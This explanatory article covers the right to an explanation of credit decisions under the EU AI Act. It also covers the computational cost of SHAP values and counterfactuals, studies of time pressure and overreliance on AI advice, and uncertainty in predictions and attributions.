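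Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date on which the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III (Council of the EU, 2026), but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the wording of the postponement does not settle whether Article 86 can take effect without them. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system. The applicant could answer that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86 and that Annex III already lists the systems concerned.

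BEUC, a campaigning organisation, wants official guidelines to interpret Article 86 in light of the CJEU's judgment. It argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and that organisations should offer explanations without being asked. Article 86 itself gives people a right to obtain an explanation but does not list the breaches that the explanation must reveal.

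Neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires a counterfactual explanation, publication of the full algorithm, or a promise to approve applicants who make the suggested change. They also do not require the organisation to test whether people who receive its explanations can predict what the model would do. The CJEU requires an explanation to be intelligible but does not say how to measure this.

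## The time it takes to compute an explanation

A lender that owes applicants an explanation first has to compute it, which can take from a fraction of a second to longer than anyone could wait. This is different from the time a person needs to use the explanation. A computer may take milliseconds to produce 200 attributions that a person needs half an hour to read, or minutes to find a counterfactual that fits in one sentence.

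A lender that sends its refusals by post can compute explanations overnight, but a loan officer meeting an applicant in person needs them within seconds.

### Why the cost grows

SHAP adds the applicant's features one at a time and averages over every possible order. Twenty features have about 2.4 quintillion orders, but a feature's effect depends only on which features came before it, and their sequence doesn't matter. A program can therefore group the orders by the set S of features that came first. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, give the formula for the share of feature i out of n features:

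share of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from another source, such as other people's applications. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

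Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and the program must compute v(S) for each one. If it averages over 100 other applicants each time, it runs the model about 105 million times. At a million runs per second, that takes under two minutes. But every extra feature doubles the number of runs, so 30 features would take about 30 hours.

For the lender's formula, a single multiplication is enough to find income's share, because an income of 40 instead of the average 50 lowers the score by 0.5 whatever else is in S. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact calculation is generally feasible only when the model has structure like this to exploit.

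The search for a nearest counterfactual grows in a similar way. An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions also has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. A program can try single changes first, then pairs, and so on, which works well if a few changes are enough to alter the outcome. With 100 questions, there are about 167,000 ways to change up to three answers, 79 million to change up to five, and 19 trillion to change up to ten.

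### What "hard" means

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. An exponential such as 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The question "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most three answers?" belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed set of changes by counting them and running the model once, though finding the changes may take much longer.

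A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is equivalent to believing that P differs from NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the question as still open and does not expect a proof soon.

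When the exact answer takes too long to compute, an approximation may be good enough. A method approximates a minimum within a factor of 2 if, for every input, the value it finds is at most twice the lowest possible value.

### Which models are easy to explain

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results for counterfactuals. The table compares some of them with Marzouk and colleagues' results for Shapley values. "Easy" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means NP-hard or worse.

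| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Easy |
| Single decision tree | Easy | Easy |
| Ensemble of decision trees | Hard | Easy for a numerical score, hard for a category |
| Neural network with ReLU units | Hard | Hard |

Most of the counterfactual results assume yes-or-no features. The Shapley results apply to the version used in common software, which fills in absent features independently of the ones present.

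In a linear model with yes-or-no features, each change moves the score by a fixed amount. If all changes count equally, a program can find the smallest set that reaches the threshold by making the most helpful changes first. In a decision tree, it can check each leaf that gives approval and count the changes needed to reach it. In an ensemble of 100 trees, the outcome depends on which leaf the application reaches in every tree, so the number of possible combinations multiplies as trees are added. A ReLU unit in a neural network passes on a positive signal and blocks a negative one. Each pattern of passing and blocking units gives a different linear formula, and a network with 1,000 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

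A tree ensemble can be easy to explain with feature attributions but hard to explain with counterfactuals. If the ensemble adds up its trees' scores, a feature's share in the total is the sum of its shares in the trees, so a program can handle each tree separately. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the TreeSHAP algorithm takes time proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves, times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that comes to 80,000 units of work. A counterfactual has to get the right result from all the trees together, so a program can't compute it one tree at a time.

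The definition of an absent feature affects how long SHAP's numbers take to compute, as well as what they mean. Suppose the program fills in missing values only from people who match the applicant on the features in S. Computing exact SHAP values this way is NP-hard even for a single decision tree when the data are an ordinary finite dataset, according to Marzouk and colleagues' table.

Extra requirements can also make counterfactuals harder to compute. Artelt and colleagues report that the search is NP-complete even for a linear classifier if a neural network judges which counterfactuals are plausible. They call it "alarming" that they found no complexity results for causal recourse.

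### Why even a rough answer can be hard to guarantee

Artelt and colleagues also proved limits on how well counterfactual explanations can be approximated. They used a version of the Wachter objective, which adds a penalty for missing the target output to the distance from the original input. If P differs from NP and the features are binary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value within even an exponential factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, for ensembles that average the outputs of their trees, and for nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar stored cases.

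The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The argument turns any such formula into a request for a counterfactual:

1. Build a network with two inputs per variable, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Give each clause a hidden unit that outputs 0 if the input satisfies the clause and a large number M if it does not. Add units that output M if an input marks a variable as both true and false.
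3. Add up the units. The output is 0 if the input satisfies the formula, and at least M otherwise.
4. Start from an input of all zeros and ask for a counterfactual with an output of 0.

With 20 variables, the network has 40 inputs. If each change counts as 1, the distance is at most 40, and so is the best value of the objective when the formula can be satisfied. A method that guaranteed a value within a factor of 1,000 of the best would then have to return 40,000 or less. If M is 201, any input that misses the target has a penalty of at least 201² = 40,401, so the method must return an input that satisfies the formula. An efficient method with this guarantee would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, which is impossible if P differs from NP. A looser guarantee only requires a larger M, and even an exponentially large M has few enough digits to keep the network small.

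These theorems assume only that P differs from NP, so they are not affected by the refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although they may still be true (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The refutation does not make explanations faster to compute either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's new algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

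### Whether good explanations are out of reach

The theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that good explanations for complex models are impossible to compute. The network in the proof encodes a logic puzzle, and a model trained on loan records may be nothing like it. Fortnow similarly points out that even if P and NP differ, programs may work well on the problems people care about.

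Finding the nearest counterfactual in a tree ensemble is NP-hard. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares three kinds of general-purpose solver for this problem on ten datasets. Constraint programming, which rules out whole ranges of values at once, was the most versatile. A solver based on logical satisfiability did particularly well on ensembles whose trees vote.

The exponential factor also comes from the penalty for missing the target and has little to do with distance. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding any input with the right output, but a lender usually has such an input already, in the file of someone it approved. If the form has 20 yes-or-no questions, that file differs from the applicant's in at most 20 answers, and the nearest counterfactual differs in at least one. Copying the approved file is a terrible explanation, but it changes at most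 20 times as many answers as the shortest one. For approximating the distance itself, Artelt and colleagues cite a much weaker limit, by Weng and colleagues, of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of units in a ReLU network, or about 7 for 1,000 units.

The new theorems cover only binary inputs, but features such as income and debt are continuous. Continuous features can make the problem easier. For nearest-neighbour models, the search is NP-complete with binary features but takes polynomial time with continuous ones and Euclidean distance. When the optimization problem is convex, meaning roughly that every local minimum is also a global minimum, a program can prove that its answer is the best. For most other continuous problems, the question is open, and Artelt and colleagues note that nobody knows how close the popular gradient methods come to the optimum.

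They suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties, which heuristics often find, instead of the best one. That seems right, since which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure someone chose. But when a heuristic finds no counterfactual, one may still exist. A lender that has promised applicants the smallest possible change, for example, needs an exact answer and may have to use a simpler model to get it.

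### Sampling

The simplest way to compute Shapley values faster is to sample the feature orders at random. The program picks an order, fills in the missing values from a randomly chosen applicant, adds the features one at a time, and records each change in the output. It repeats this and averages the results. With 20 features, 100 orders take 2,100 runs of the model.

Sampling introduces random error, which shrinks slowly. If a feature's effect varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 samples will typically be off by about 0.03. Reducing that to 0.003 takes 10,000 samples. Features with similar shares may swap ranks when the program runs again. KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, samples subsets and fits a linear formula to the results, but Marzouk and colleagues note that it offers no formal guarantee. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) add in *Verified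 SHAP* that such estimates can be inaccurate when features interact strongly. Researchers have also had to test these estimates on toy networks or simpler models, where they can compute the exact values for comparison.

A program can find a counterfactual by trying random changes to the input and keeping the closest one that produces the desired output. One run of the model confirms that the result is valid, so the only thing sampling can't guarantee is that no closer counterfactual exists.

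### Methods that can stop at any moment

An interruptible method, often called an "anytime" method, has a usable answer soon after it starts and improves it for as long as it runs. Boetius and colleagues developed one for the Shapley values of neural networks. To find a feature's share, it works as follows:

1. Put all the sets of other features into one group.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on how much adding the feature could change the output for any set in the group. The program does this by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values.
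3. Multiply the limits by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula, and add up the results over all groups. The true share lies between the two totals.
4. Split a group into the sets that contain some other feature and the sets that do not, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose a missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 if the applicant's debt is already in the set and by 0.2 if it is not. With a single group, the program can only narrow the share to between −0.8 and −0.2. After it splits the sets by whether they contain debt, each group has a weight of one half and a single possible effect, so the share is exactly −0.5. In a real network, the limits in step 2 may be wider than the true range, and the program may need many more splits.

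Stopping early gives a wider range, but the range still contains the exact value. A range from −0.3 to 0.2 would not show whether the feature helped or hurt. Boetius and colleagues proved that their method eventually reaches the exact value, and that for a linear model it does so at the first step. In the worst case, it still takes exponential time. They report that it handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods.

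Solvers for counterfactuals can also keep the best answer found so far, so a user who stops one early gets a valid counterfactual, though it may not be the nearest. A gradient search like the one Wachter and colleagues used is less suited to early stopping, because it may approach the decision boundary from the wrong side. In the loan example, stopping the search at a score of −0.0625 would have given the applicant advice that still led to refusal.

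### Models trained to produce explanations

Amortised methods do most of the computation in advance. They train a second model to output explanations directly, which spreads the training time over all later explanations. FastSHAP, from 2022, trained a neural network to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. Its estimates are approximate, and a user cannot tell from the output how far off they are.

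Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026) apply the idea to recourse in *PAR*. They fit one probability model to accepted applications and another to refused ones. They then train a generator that receives the applicant's unchangeable features, a score for how typical the application is of accepted ones, and a summary of similar accepted cases. For each changeable feature, the generator outputs a probability for every possible value. Training favours outputs that lead to approval, change little and resemble accepted cases. When an applicant asks for advice, the program takes the most probable value of each feature. An optional local search then undoes unnecessary changes, or tries other changes if the advice wouldn't lead to approval.

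The table shows results on the German credit data. LiCE solves a new optimization problem for each person, and DiCE is the library mentioned earlier that generates varied counterfactuals.

| Method | Seconds per counterfactual | Valid | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 145.2 | 100% | 7.04 | 7.1 |
| LiCE | 2.9 | 99% | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| PAR | 0.09 | 95% | 10.49 | 6.9 |
| PAR with local search | 1.0 | 100% | 6.00 | 3.6 |

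Explaining 10,000 refusals one after another would take LiCE about eight hours and PAR about 15 minutes. But PAR's counterfactuals were 22 times as far from the original application as LiCE's and changed nearly six more features. Local search reduced these differences somewhat but used up about a third of the time saved. On a larger credit dataset, LiCE took two minutes per case and produced valid counterfactuals for only 6% of applicants. PAR did so for 86%, and its counterfactuals were also closer to the original applications.

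These comparisons are rough. Sabu and colleagues took the other methods' times from the LiCE paper. PAR also sorts continuous features into bands and uses its own classifier on them, so the methods did not explain the same model. The times also exclude training. If training took an hour, PAR without local search would have a lower total time than LiCE on the German data only after about 1,270 explanations.

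PAR needs a new generator whenever the list of unchangeable features changes. This is awkward for recourse because applicants differ in what they can change. Someone who cannot move to a better-paid job needs a generator that treats income as fixed, but amortisation saves time only when many applicants share a generator.

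## The time people have to use an explanation

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians who were thinking aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and over 30 seconds on each explanation from another method. At 17 seconds each, a loan officer with 60 applications a day would spend 17 minutes a day reading explanations, not counting any time spent checking them.

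People are under time pressure when they have to decide sooner than they otherwise would. They then face a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because deciding faster usually means making more mistakes.

### What haste does to an explanation

Suppose an applicant's file wrongly shows a missed payment. The model recommends refusing the loan, with the explanation that the missed payment lowered the score by 0.8. A loan officer with time might check the applicant's bank statements and find the error. One in a hurry sees a sensible reason and refuses the loan, so the explanation has only made bad advice more convincing. *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (Wabro, 2024) raises the same worry about medicine.

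Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, expect time pressure to strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. An AI recommendation can act as an anchor if it arrives before a person has thought about the case.

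Following advice without checking it can still be the better choice. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time and takes one minute to follow, while checking it takes five minutes and raises accuracy to 95%. In an hour, an officer who follows the advice makes 54 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. An officer who checks it decides only 12 cases, about 11 of them correctly. If undecided cases do neither good nor harm, following the advice is better unless a wrong decision does more than about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also uses cost-benefit analysis to study how people work with explanations.

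### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked crowdworkers to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules led only to an intermediate symptom, which another rule used. Participants scored 1 for the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms, 0.5 for a correct but inferior one, and 0 for a wrong one.

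A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, and participants could check this explanation against the rules. One group had no AI. A second saw the recommendation and explanation with the puzzle. A third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements.

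The researchers created time pressure with two clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the digits turned red, but participants could carry on. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the timers. When the advice came first, they followed 51% of the faulty recommendations without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But people who started without timers were faster in their second untimed shift, which followed a timed one, than in their first. They had learned to hurry and kept doing so, which made the timed and untimed shifts more alike.

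The second experiment avoided this problem. Each of its 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any.

| | Score, untimed | Score, timed | Seconds per alien, untimed | Seconds per alien, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
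| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Judging by the published standard errors, that is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the true increase is plausibly between 7 and 29 points.

Time pressure raised overreliance by only 8 points among people who answered before seeing the advice. Under time pressure, their overreliance was also significantly lower than that of people who saw the advice first (p = 0.04). This suggests that answering first offers some protection. However, the 10-point difference between the two groups' increases has a standard error of about 9 points, so the experiment does not establish that time pressure affects the groups differently.

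The extra overreliance had little effect on accuracy. Only 40% of the recommendations were faulty, so following 18% more of them affected about 7% of the puzzles, and half of the faulty recommendations still earned half a point. People who saw the advice first also became much faster than those who answered first. At the average speeds in the table, they would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score 22 points, while those who answered first would treat 22 and score 17. Without timers, both groups would score about 12. Seeing the advice first was therefore better under time pressure if only the total score matters, but it also led to more mistakes in total, which an emergency department might not accept.

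Participants always saw the recommendation and the explanation together, so the experiments cannot show which one they relied on. The puzzles also required no prior knowledge, whereas a doctor or loan officer can weigh the advice against their own experience.

### Pressure in other tasks

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared different explanations. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews. One group saw no explanations, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw text written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had to justify whatever label the classifier gave, so its text did not faithfully describe the classifier's reasons. Each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but in one condition participants had to answer within 30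 seconds to get it.

Under the time limit, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have taken 30 and still earned the bonus. Accuracy fell slightly. ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice only when there was no time limit.

Haduong and Smith think that anxious participants relied too heavily on the AI. Greater reliance alone would have made them accept correct advice more often, but they accepted it less often with both kinds of explanation. In the regressions, pressure had a significant effect on accuracy but not on either measure of reliance. The evidence that pressure reduced accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did so.

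In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) had 239 people search "Where's Waldo?" pictures with an AI's help. A time limit made them less accurate and more willing to follow the AI. Mock-ups of LIME's highlighting made people faster and also more willing to follow the AI, but no more accurate. They were more willing to follow it even when it wrongly suggested that Waldo was absent, which Greinecker compares to a doctor accepting that a patient has no tumour.

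Experts can respond to time pressure in a similar way. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts made half of their judgements under time pressure. This increased their reliance on the AI but seemed to weaken confirmation bias, here their tendency to follow the AI more when it repeated their own earlier mistake.

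Explanations do not always slow clinicians down. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows*, which the journal *Human Factors* published in 2026, examines how they affect ophthalmologists' efficiency in diagnosis and treatment. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists checked images for diabetic eye disease. They were significantly faster with an AI's predictions and explanations than with predictions alone or no AI, though the explanations added little accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found no significant change in average time per case (p = 0.774). Clinicians with five years' experience or less took about 32% less time, but this was only a possible trend.

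The format of an explanation may account for some of these differences. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment with 22 physicians, the effect of format on completion time depended on how reliable the system was. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small screens. All the explanations delayed people's choices, but when they were always on display, structured ones added less than half as much time as unstructured ones.

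### Having the time but not using it

People may skim an explanation even when nobody is hurrying them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

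The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. Some of them may still have read other explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

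Skimming did not seem to hurt their performance. People were right in 75% of the final choices they made in under two seconds and 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds. They probably took longer over harder cases, so the figures do not show that reading reduces accuracy, but they suggest that people can sensibly skip some explanations.

Longer reading also did not reliably help people judge the advice. The explanations gave the same kind of information through highlighting, a bar chart or text. Compared with no explanation, text quadrupled the time people spent and multiplied their odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5. Among people with no experience of AI, 77% of those given text switched when the AI was right, and 73% switched when it was wrong.

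Some people avoid explanations because they don't want to know what is in them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the participants decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when offered them.

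Chan also varied how participants were paid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than people with neutral pay. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. People who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation, so skipping the explanation made it easier to accept that recommendation. Chan calls this pattern "willful ignorance".

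A second experiment found another reason for passing up an explanation. Participants could pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused an AI's "high risk" label. After learning that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate, they were willing to pay 25.6% less, even though the explanation should have become more valuable because a label based on the gap would now be misleading. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

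More time would help loan officers who want to read an explanation but are too rushed to do so. It would do little for officers whose bonus gives them a reason to avoid the explanation, or for those who don't see how it relates to what they already know. A lender would have to change the bonus for the first group and give the second some guidance.

### Fitting explanations to the time available

The best arrangement depends on the situation, so a system could show its advice at once when a case is easy and ask for the person's own answer first when the case is hard and the person tends to overrely. Swaroop and colleagues explored this idea with the timed participants who saw a mix of arrangements. On hard puzzles, the half who overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster with the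 advice first.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. The group probably included about two dozen overreliers, and at the average speed each would have seen only about four hard puzzles in each arrangement. Other experiments suggest that adaptation can work. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, reduced overreliance by adapting to users' trust and inserting forced pauses. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos in which a system learned by trial and error what help to give. People using it made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always got the AI's answer.

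To adapt to time pressure, a system needs a measure of how much time people have. A clock can measure a deadline but not how hurried a person feels. Haduong and Smith's participants rushed with ten seconds to spare, and Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timers were gone. The system also needs an estimate of how long its message takes to absorb. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 people playing a game took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on a brief cue, close to the 3 seconds that a model of attention had predicted. But the cue only indicated which colour of coin to collect, and a table of attributions is much harder to take in.

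The system must also recognise which cases are hard. Swaroop and colleagues knew which puzzles were hard because they had designed them. They suggest that a real system could use the AI's uncertainty instead, which assumes that the AI is more uncertain about cases people find difficult. That assumption would have failed in their experiment, because the AI was equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard puzzles.

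How much a particular person overrelies may be the hardest thing to measure. In the second experiment, people's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted whether they would overrely in the last ten. At the timed group's speed when advice came first, people would have seen only about six faulty recommendations in those first ten minutes, so a system could quickly learn who overrelies. But it would have to know which recommendations were faulty. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could test its loan officers on old cases with known outcomes, but they might behave differently in a test.

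The system would also have to test people under realistic time pressure. In the first experiment, overreliance in an initial timed shift predicted later overreliance, but overreliance in an initial untimed shift did not (p = 0.64). Even a good measurement may become outdated, because the system's choices can change the person's habits. In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found signs that people learn different ways of using an AI depending on the help they have already received.

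## Uncertainty in the prediction and uncertainty in the explanation

A system that adapts its help to the AI's uncertainty needs a number for that uncertainty, but "uncertainty" can refer to several different things. Suppose the lender converts its score z into a probability of repayment with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 0 means 50%. The refused applicant, at −0.6, gets 35%. The lender could then make three separate statements:

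- "The model gives you a 35% chance of repaying." This is how unsure the model is of its output.
- "It is unsure mainly because few past applicants had debts like yours." This is why the model is unsure.
- "Your debt lowered your score by between 0.7 and 0.9." This is how unsure the lender is of its explanation.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. If thousands of past borrowers had this applicant's exact figures and 35% of them repaid, the lender could not learn from more records of the same kind whether this applicant will repay. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. If the lender has never lent to anyone with an income of 40 and a debt of 300, its model's prediction for such an applicant is a guess, and lending to some people like that would improve it.

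A common way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the usual formulas, which use entropy. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% probability and 0 for a certainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

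| | First model | Second model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applicant | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unusual applicant | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Both applicants have an average probability of 50%, so a lender that reported only the average would hide the difference between them.

The results also depend on the kinds of model the lender considers. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear model's confidence increases with an input's distance from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. The lender's formula would give a probability of repayment close to 1 for someone with an income of 1,000, even if no past borrower had earned more than 100. An ensemble of more flexible models might produce conflicting predictions for that person.

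### Where the division is disputed

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move. A coin toss normally counts as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Similarly, if the lender started recording job security, some of the variation in repayment that had looked random would become predictable. But the lender would then have fewer comparable past borrowers for each applicant, so epistemic uncertainty could rise.

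Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (the uncertainty that more data would remove) can contradict the usual measure of it (the remainder in the table above). Put in terms of loans, Young's counterexample is a lender that has only lent to employees. Either all self-employed people repay or none do, and the lender considers both equally likely. Under the measure, all of this uncertainty counts as epistemic. Yet a million more loans to employees would not reduce it, although a single loan to a self-employed person would remove it.

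Young divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The third kind matters to lenders because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Young objects to calling uncertainty epistemic whenever any data at all could remove it, because this abandons the definition people use when they decide what data to collect. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence of the two-way division in which "reducible" always means reducible by stated changes to the setup, such as adding records or features or using a richer class of models. In practice this is close to Young's view, since both require the lender to say what it could change.

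Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Suppose the evidence has ruled out every model except two, which give opposite answers with full confidence. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but near its minimum if it depends on how many models remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the two-way division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as contradictory and proposes a replacement.

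Any explanation of uncertainty that starts from an ensemble faces the problem that disagreement among the ensemble's members may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Young shows that under one form of training the disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under another, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting.

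### When the prediction is certain and the explanation is not

Suppose the lender's files record debt twice, once as the applicant declared it and once as a credit agency reported it, and the two figures always match. The lender retrains its model several times. The table shows four possible results for the refused applicant. In every model, the applicant's income adds 2.0 and the missed payment subtracts 0.8. All shares are measured from zero.

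| Retrained model | Declared debt | Agency's debt figure | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on declared debt | −0.8 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| All weight on the agency's figure | 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Weight split, low constant | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Weight split, high constant | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The two models that each put all the weight on a different debt figure make the same prediction for every real application, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The attribution, however, moves entirely from one figure to the other. Debt as a whole lowers the score by 0.8 in both models, so only the division between the two figures is uncertain. The lender could avoid the problem by reporting a single attribution for debt.

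That would not be enough if the figures differed. Suppose an applicant correctly declares a debt of 5 but the agency wrongly reports 20. The model that uses declared debt gives a score of 0 and approves the loan, while the one that uses the agency's figure gives −0.6 and refuses it. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which figure the model used.

The prediction can be uncertain even when the explanation is not. The two models that split the weight differ only in the constant, so one refuses the loan and the other approves it, but each feature has the same share in both. Chance can also make the prediction uncertain. An applicant whose score is exactly 0 has a 50% chance of repaying, but the lender can still state precisely how much each feature contributed to that estimate.

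### Putting intervals on attributions

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate attributions from a random sample of altered inputs, so their results vary from run to run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to show how large this variation is. Both methods work as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the input, run the model on each one and weight the copies, as LIME or KernelSHAP would.
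2. Assume that each output equals a linear formula plus an error, with larger errors allowed for copies that have less weight.
3. Start with almost no assumptions about the formula's coefficients and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable different values are, given the outputs.
4. Report the most probable value of each coefficient, which is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP answer, with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

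The program can also estimate how many more copies it needs to produce a range of a given width. For images of handwritten digits, the estimates ran from 200 to 20,000 copies, depending on the image and the width requested.

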